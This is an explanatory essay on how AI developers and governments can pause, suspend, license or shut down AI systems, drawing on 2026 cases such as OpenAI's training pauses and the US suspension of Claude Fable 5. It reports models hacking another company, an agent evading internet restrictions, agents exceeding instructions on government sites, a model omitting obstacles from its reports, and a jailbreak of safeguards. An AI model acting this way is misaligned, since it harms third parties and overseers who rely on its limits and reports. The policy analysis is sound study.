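The hospital may see this as an advantage. If it has its own copy of the scan-reading software, it doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw the product, raise the price or go bankrupt. Patients' scans can also stay in the building. With open weights, the developer loses the power to stop any use of the software, whether harmful or good.

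### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected projects one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. It covered only the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued after the two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according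 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The two-week "pause" therefore lasted longer than two weeks for some of the work, and much of the company never stopped.

The pause was costly for OpenAI, which says that tightening security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and will continue to do so after training restarts. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news article, that executives would not estimate how long the new procedures might delay them, and that OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to safety work. A company can therefore keep working during a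 pause, and that work may later make up for some of the lost time.

The second pause was shorter but broader. In September an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The August pause had allowed smaller runs and evaluations, but this one halted nearly all work with the most capable models inside the company.

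News reports disagree about what prompted OpenAI to pause training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, says OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. Perhaps OpenAI stopped training on the 20th and announced the pause five days later, when it disclosed what its agents had done.

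OpenAI has ended its September pause. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. It then resumed training with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI disclosed the restart about three weeks later, on 23 October.

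OpenAI set the condition for ending its pause and decided when it had met it. Outsiders could check only some of this. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pause may well have ended for good reasons, but the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

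Neither pause took a product away from a customer, so the pauses prove little about a developer's ability to stop or reduce use of its system. They show that a developer can stop its own training at short notice, even when this is expensive. They also delayed systems that people would otherwise have used sooner. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

### The model that OpenAI scrapped

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The updated model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

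This was a limit on release, separate from the pause in training. OpenAI never lifted it for GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped that version and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers who wanted a better OpenAI model than GPT-6 Astra had to wait 50 days after the announcement.

GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI held out for after rejecting GPT-6.1, was not better behaved than its existing model in every respect. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 over how well it stayed within its authority and how it told users about the work it had done. According to the safety report on GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles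 when it reported on its work, which sounds close to OpenAI's second complaint about GPT-6.1. It may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the comparison is with an older model.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, used to have a stronger commitment. It had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic began its explanation with the case of a single developer that pauses to put safety measures in place.

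The trouble with that case is that rivals may keep going. Suppose the leading developer is about to build a model with some dangerous ability, and the next developer is ten weeks behind. If the leader pauses and the rival works at its usual speed, the world gets the dangerous model later by

delay = min(length of pause, leader's head start).

If a developer is ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival, pausing for two weeks delays the arrival of a new AI capability by two weeks. Pausing for 20 weeks delays it by only ten, because the rival gets there first. The developer then loses its lead to a rival that may be less careful.

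This is a serious argument against long pauses by one company, but a weak one against short pauses. A developer with a ten-week lead can take two weeks to fix its security and still be ahead. The formula also covers only when the first dangerous model appears. OpenAI paused largely because its agents were getting into other people's systems, and it could stop them whatever its rivals did.

Promising in advance to pause can also help, because it gives a company's rivals some reason to think they won't lose out by pausing too. If the company withdraws the promise, they have less reason to hold back. But a promise that a company would break under pressure may be worse than none, because other people will rely on it.

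In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had just stopped part of its training. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so each had a strong financial reason not to fall behind.

### Pausing together

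If every developer pauses for 20 weeks, the delay in the example is the full 20 weeks. A partial agreement also helps. Suppose a third developer is 15 weeks behind the leader. If the first two pause together for 20 weeks, the delay rises from ten weeks to 15, which is how long the third takes to catch up. The agreement works as long as its members stay ahead of the best company outside it.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement may be hard to reach.

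Competition may make it hard for a developer to stop or limit its own system. In a working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists five conditions under which competitors fail to restrain themselves even though they would all gain from it: there are several independent players; each faces a yes-or-no choice that affects the others; each does better by carrying on, whatever the rest do; all end up worse off when everyone carries on than when everyone holds back; and nobody can easily enforce an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize".

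Within a year OpenAI had paused twice, so that statement was too strong. Two of the conditions probably did not hold. OpenAI could stop some work and continue the rest, so its choice was never simply yes or no. Continuing may not have been more profitable either, since a company whose models keep hacking strangers can expect lawsuits and lost customers. But Dasdan may be right about pauses long enough to hurt the company. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, though it held back some work for longer, and it released GPT-6.2 just days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

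Competitors who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, because each can punish the others for cheating. Dasdan points out that this requires them to be patient, to expect their dealings to continue indefinitely, and to see what the others are doing. The last requirement is a problem for AI developers. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't disclose it until 23 October, a delay twice as long as the pause. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on public announcements, would have stayed paused for three extra weeks. Any serious agreement would need outsiders who can see when training stops and starts.

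### What a developer can do for good use

Developers have far less control over whether people use their systems well. They can forbid bad uses and make good ones cheaper or easier, but customers still have to put the good uses into practice.

Price is a developer's most obvious tool for influencing how much its system is used. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work at lower cost. The lower price will increase use among customers who held back because of it. A developer could also build a version for radiologists and train the staff, but the doctors might still not read the results.

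Developers may have little reason to care whether doctors use their software's results. A company that charges per scan earns the same whether the doctor studies the result or ignores it. Its interest in good use is mostly indirect, because a hospital that gets nothing from the software may cancel the next year, though it will already have paid for the current one.

A developer can also give its product away. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes an offer of up to $84 million in credits for Codex, the company's coding tool, to eligible college and technical-school students in Ohio. The offer accompanies a large data-centre project in the same state, so goodwill may be part of the purpose. Credits that students never claim cost OpenAI nothing. To find out whether the programme does any good, someone would have to compare students who received credits with similar students who did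 not, and see who had learned to program a year later. Counting claimed credits would not be enough, because students can use them to have Codex do their homework without learning to program.

Even when a developer puts its own model to good use, the benefit can depend on other people. While OpenAI was testing its defences in September, its agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. According to The Straits Times, a fix for the root cause was in Brotli's source code as early as February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. Updated versions have since come out. OpenAI could find and report the flaw, but the people who run the affected websites have to install the update.

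## Can a government stop or limit deployment?

A government can stop deployment of a hosted AI model within hours if the developer obeys. The United States did so in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch. Stopping a particular use of AI is much harder, because users can switch to a rival's model, a foreign model or a private copy.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

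On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

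Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive told the government, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, says that the requirement applied until further notice and that breaking it could bring criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals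 in the US, including Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night but kept its older models available. It said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Americans at home therefore lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Suppose a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and its nationality check catches 99% of those. It would miss 500,000 people, and serving any of them could break the law. If the company shuts everyone out, it loses sales but breaks no rule. A company that faces heavy penalties for serving prohibited users, and none for turning away permitted users, will probably turn away too many people.

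### The dispute over the flaw

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the Amazon technique was narrow and had found only minor, already known flaws. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the attack code.

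The company ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their signatures show that they found the company's case convincing, but they may not have tested the model themselves.

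The government's reasons are less clear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says the letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Perhaps he named the danger but did not explain why it had become urgent three days after launch.

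Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official then blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both sources are unnamed and have an interest in the dispute. The government and Anthropic had also fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models, which makes it harder to tell how much the flaw itself mattered.

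The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* says the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies that his department had never used in this way. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules cover things that leave the country, while customers use a model like Fable remotely. Reddie considers the question unsettled. Anthropic obeyed at once, so the order worked before anyone had established whether it was lawful.

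### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the order's remaining controls after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

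Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that government testers agree the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product.

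Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It said it would quickly report serious bypasses of those safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, and some extend work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how many the government demanded.

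The company never denied that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

### Did the use stop?

The order clearly stopped people from using Fable 5. Whether it stopped the use that worried officials depends on what that use was.

If officials feared that people would find simple software flaws, the order probably achieved little. On Anthropic's evidence, nearly all of this use could have moved the same evening to GPT-5.5 or to Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lutnick's letter bound neither supplier.

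The order may have achieved much more if officials feared the stronger abilities of Mythos 5, since by Anthropic's account no other model could match them. But the partners who lost those abilities had been using them for defence. An attacker could have gained access to them only by stealing the model or by finding a way around Fable's safeguards that was much more powerful than Amazon's method.

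Anthropic's best argument against the order is therefore also evidence that restraint is difficult. If other models could easily do what Fable did, there was less reason to suspend Fable, and suspending it could prevent less.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Three years earlier, in March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. As with Fable, the government got a quick result because the developer cooperated, and the service returned within weeks, once the developer had made changes.

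The main difference was that ChatGPT stayed available everywhere else. A website usually works out a visitor's country from their internet address. A person in Milan can appear to be in Zurich by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer somewhere else. A VPN did not help anyone who wanted Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic no longer offered it in any country.

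A government that wants to limit the side effects of a block may have to accept more evasion. Italy's block did not affect users in other countries, but determined Italians could get around it. The Fable suspension was almost impossible to evade because it cut off every customer in the world.

### Standing powers in Europe

The AI Act lets the European Union stop an AI system without stretching export law. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply whichever company supplies the software. Officials still have to find the employers who break them, but an employer cannot get around a ban by switching from an American product to a Chinese one, as a customer could when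 only Fable was unavailable.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A provider that ignores a Commission request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

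These powers apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so the Commission can act against a supplier whose home government does nothing. But it can only keep a product off the European market. A company might respond as OpenAI did in Italy, by blocking European connections and continuing to operate elsewhere, and some Europeans would then use VPNs to get around the block.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

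The American government had to use export law to stop Fable 5, but a bill before Congress would give it a power designed for AI. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the largest systems to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a developer to use them. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or behaving in unintended ways that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

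Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the bill, officials would order the company to shut down a system rather than do it themselves, and that they could start with a milder measure, such as reducing the system's computing power.

A developer would have to obey the order while appealing it. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court.

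A company that defied an emergency order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. That may not be enough to make the largest developers obey. A system that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in

$7.3 billion ÷ 365 = $20 million a day,

so a company that earns more than this from one system could lose more revenue by switching it off than by paying the fine. The government could also take the company to court, however, and few companies would defy a judge as well.

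The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, the company offers it to outsiders, and the system earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a new system for its first months, however dangerous it is. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill might not have covered it in June 2026. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap. Even if it did, tricking a model into finding software flaws would probably not count as an incident, so the bill might not have allowed the Fable order.

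The bill might also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. This is a large gap, because a developer's own staff often use a powerful model before anyone else does. The Fable order covered at least part of that internal use, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

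Critics doubt that the power would work in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The shutdown in the Fable case took only a few hours, which suggests he is too pessimistic about that step. He may be right about the whole process, since officials have to learn of an incident before they can act, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report one. Thierer also worries that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

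On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its main sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress began on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he can reintroduce it under better conditions, because he will be in the House Democratic leadership and his party will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The president would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

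### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

A government that can switch off today's hosted models may not keep that power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could prevent governments from restraining advanced AI later if they came to see it as an unacceptable danger. Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe or help someone build a model that could.

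He starts with a plan for stopping their development. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspect one another to make sure nobody cheats. People could keep using existing models.

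Barnett then describes 15 developments that could make the plan harder or impossible. Governments might lose track of the chips, or training might become cheap enough to escape the limit. Someone might build or release a catastrophically dangerous model before the plan begins. The plan might also become politically impossible, for example because society depends on AI or because rival states refuse inspections. He rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

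Cheaper training is one of the five. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the training time stays the same, two years of progress would reduce the number of chips to

10,000 ÷ 3² = 1,111 at the slow rate, or

10,000 ÷ 60² = 3 at the fast rate.

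An inspector might still find a cluster of 1,111 chips, but three chips would fit under a desk. The estimates are so far apart that governments can learn little from them about how much time they have.

Stopping the use of a dangerous model is even harder than stopping its training. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, so a developer that deletes a model cannot prove to a foreign government that no copies remain. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters to prevent all use. Barnett concludes that they should instead prevent dangerous models from being trained.

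He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and takes this as a reason to act early. That is reasonable if early action requires little sacrifice, as he says. But one of his proposals would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing power from cloud companies. A hospital that wants its own machines so that no supplier can cut it off would have to give up some of that independence.

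Congress may soon do part of what he recommends. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The three bills would restrict the sale of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that exported chips should also carry a tag showing which country they go to. Such rules would help governments keep track of chips.

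### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, is more sceptical that governments can stop AI development at all, and gives three reasons in *Regulating AI Development* (2026).

He begins with verification. Inspectors can find a secret nuclear programme because it needs large plants and rare materials. AI training can't be detected this way, he argues, because from outside, a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can then copy the finished model in seconds.

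Countries also tend to keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Koonin points to climate treaties, whose signatories have repeatedly missed their targets. He expects even more cheating on an AI treaty because AI brings military as well as economic advantages. He thinks open societies would mostly comply, while authoritarian governments could ignore the treaty without being detected.

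Koonin's third reason is that AI does so much good. A country that stops developing it gives up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, whereas few voters miss a nuclear weapon that their country decided not to build. He doubts that any government could sustain a halt on AI development for long.

Koonin and Barnett disagree about whether outsiders can detect training, partly because they are thinking of training runs of different sizes. Koonin's example is a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, which is small by the standards of the leading developers. Barnett is thinking of runs on tens of thousands of chips, most of which are now in a few large data centres. Both may be right today, but if training keeps getting cheaper, clusters like Koonin's will be able to train more dangerous models, and his objection will apply to those models too.

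### Do these arguments apply to deployment?

Koonin says his constraints apply to development. He thinks a government can feasibly regulate domestic use of AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, and notes that governments already do. Barnett appears to say the opposite, that training is much easier to restrain than use.

Koonin and Barnett disagree less than it seems, because they are concerned with cases that require different levels of compliance. Ordinary regulation can succeed in the kind Koonin has in mind, such as a health ministry banning a faulty scan reader. If 95% of hospitals obey, most patients are safer, and inspectors can look for the other 5% through invoices and medical records. Ordinary regulation can't succeed in the kind Barnett fears, such as a model that can help anyone make a biological weapon. Even if 95% of the people who have a copy delete it, the remaining 5%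 may be enough for a catastrophe.

Koonin's constraints also apply to deployment, but to different degrees. Verification is a serious problem when people run private copies of a model, but a minor one when a hospital openly uses a commercial product. Self-interest matters less than it does for development, because a government can restrict use at home without a treaty, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT. Self-interest matters more when a government restrains its exporters, because their foreign customers can buy from another country, as Fable's customers could.

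The benefits of AI may make deployment even harder to stop than development. People notice the same day if they lose a model they already use, whereas they don't know what they are missing if a future model is never released. The 80 security experts signed their letter two days after Fable was switched off. Barnett's plan leaves existing models in use partly to avoid such opposition.

Even so, MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October Lieu and the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie both supported a kill switch for dangerous systems but opposed slowing the development of new ones. Guthrie thought a global pause would be hard to enforce and said China would not stop.

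## What does a licence add to a ban or a pause?

A licence requires the developer to convince an official before deployment, which makes it a stronger restraint than a ban or a pause. In a few cases, the official can also ask for something useful in return. The kill switch that Lieu and Guthrie support would apply later, to a dangerous system already in use.

### How a licence works

A licence differs most from a ban when nobody yet knows whether a system is safe. Under a ban, companies can sell anything the government has not forbidden. If the health ministry suspects that a scan reader misses tumours in women, it has to investigate and issue an order, and hospitals keep using the software in the meantime. Under a licence, the software stays off the market until the company shows that it works for women.

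A licence also requires a developer to persuade someone outside the company before it can proceed, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to end its September pause.

American drug law shows how much it matters what happens when a regulator does not act. Under a 1938 law, a company had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but it could normally start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for explicit approval before selling it. From then on, a new drug stayed off the market if the agency did nothing.

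Licence conditions let the ministry approve a product it still has doubts about. For example, it might license the scan reader for adults only and require the company to report missed tumours each quarter.

A licensing rule covers every supplier that wants to sell in the country, including companies that don't exist yet. The order against Claude Fable 5 bound only Anthropic. Licensing also works better for open weights than a later ban does, because it applies before anyone has downloaded a copy. But a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad may never apply for a licence, and people in the country can still download them.

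### Two ways to be wrong

A licensor can approve a harmful product or refuse a useful one. Suppose companies submit 100 AI tools that read medical scans for licensing. Eighty are good and would each save 10 lives a year, while 20 are faulty and would each cause 30 deaths a year. The table compares three policies.

| Test | Good readers approved | Faulty readers approved | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net |
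|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Moderate | 70 | 4 | 700 | 120 | 580 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The strict test does no more good than having no test, but an official may still prefer it. If an approved reader misses a tumour, the patient's family can find out, sue the hospital and complain to a newspaper. If a patient dies because the ministry refused a good reader, the family probably never learns that the reader existed. The official takes the blame for the 120 deaths under the moderate test, and hardly anyone notices the 500 extra lives it saves.

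The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the less visible error in a 1973 study of the 1962 drug law. He estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law and compared this with the number that appeared. Introductions had fallen by more than half, which he attributed to the law. He found little evidence that the law had kept useless drugs from patients, such as a drop in the number of new drugs that doctors tried and later abandoned. He concluded that the law's net cost to patients was about the same as that of a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

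Critics doubted both parts of the argument. Introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too, perhaps because companies had already made the easier discoveries. Prescriptions are also a poor guide to whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and their doctors credit the drug. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain and found that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. The law therefore probably held back some useful drugs, though fewer than Peltzman's method implies.

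### Approval without use

A licensor can avoid both errors and still see little benefit. The American company Achaogen developed plazomicin, an antibiotic for serious urinary infections that resist other drugs. The FDA approved it in 2018, and Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019 because it had sold very little. Hospitals had good reason to hold back. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic more slowly if doctors save it for patients whom older, cheaper drugs cannot help, and few patients needed plazomicin. The approval allowed sales but could not supply the buyers. (Guaranteed purchases are one way to pay for a drug that is most useful in reserve.)

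Something similar happened with AI chips. In December 2025 the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped as of that month. The trade also needed consents other than the department's.

### Permissions that carry a duty

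Regulators can sometimes get a company to act in exchange for a permission, as they do with radio licences. Two phone companies that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so regulators give one company the exclusive right to use it. These rights are scarce, and companies pay billions for them. Regulators can therefore attach build-out duties, which require the holder to put the frequency to use. Some early American mobile licences required the company to cover a third of the people in its area within five years and two-thirds within ten, or risk losing the licence.

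The value of a licence limits how much a regulator can demand in return for it. Suppose a licence is worth €50 million to a phone company, and each mast in a remote valley loses €1 million. The company will accept a duty to build 40 masts, because it still makes €10 million. If the regulator demands 60, the company is better off giving up the licence, and the valleys get no masts.

Most AI licences are probably worth too little to fund service to unprofitable customers. A ministry that licenses one good AI scan reader has no reason to refuse nine others, and competition among ten sellers leaves little profit to subsidise service to rural hospitals. The ministry could make the licence valuable by granting only one, but then every hospital would face a monopoly.

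Better candidates are permissions that are already scarce, such as a connection to an overloaded electricity grid for a new data centre, or exclusive access to a national archive of scans for training. Permission to release a frontier model in a large market may also be worth billions, even though several developers can hold it at once. A government could grant that permission on condition that the developer serves rural hospitals at cost. But the developer has to believe that the government would refuse, and refusing a safe model would also hurt all its other users.

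Even when a duty of this kind succeeds, it only makes the technology available. People in the valleys used the new masts because they already wanted phones. If doctors at a rural hospital don't trust the scan reader, a duty to install it there won't make them trust it.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no general licence for frontier models. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter that shut down Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

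A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, so officials may see it well over a month before the public.

Developers can decline all of this. The order adds that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

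The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A licensor could have made such access a condition of release. The order doesn't tie access to model review, so a developer can have its model reviewed without helping any of these institutions.

Officials completed the detailed framework for these reviews by their deadline of 1 August. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. The framework is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

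### A licence in all but name?

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. There is a good argument for this description. The order says that its section on model releases does not authorise licensing, but it doesn't stop officials from using other laws, as the commerce secretary did with Fable 5. Anthropic got its model back after improving the safeguards, and promised to show officials future models earlier. Other developers could see what might happen to a company that released a model over the government's objections.

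Whether this makes the review compulsory in practice depends on what a developer loses by skipping it. Suppose the review delays a launch by d days. Suppose it also lowers the chance of a later suspension by p, and a suspension lasts s days. If only lost days matter, the developer should accept the review when

d < p × s.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A review that lowers the chance of a similar suspension by 50 percentage points is worth accepting if it delays the launch by less than 9.5 days. A full 30-day delay would not be worth accepting even if it prevented a suspension that was otherwise certain.

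But the calculation involves more than lost days. Anthropic could not know that its suspension would last only 19 days, and customers who switch to a rival may not return. A developer can also run its final tests during the officials' review, which may reduce the delay to a few days. However, someone close to Anthropic said officials had approved Fable 5 before suspending it. If so, a review may offer little protection.

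For a large American developer that depends on the American government's goodwill, the review probably works much like a licence. But it is less reliable than a licence, because a model can still go on sale without being submitted. It has even less effect on a Chinese company that publishes its weights, since that company doesn't need the American government's goodwill.

### The White House Accord

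On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

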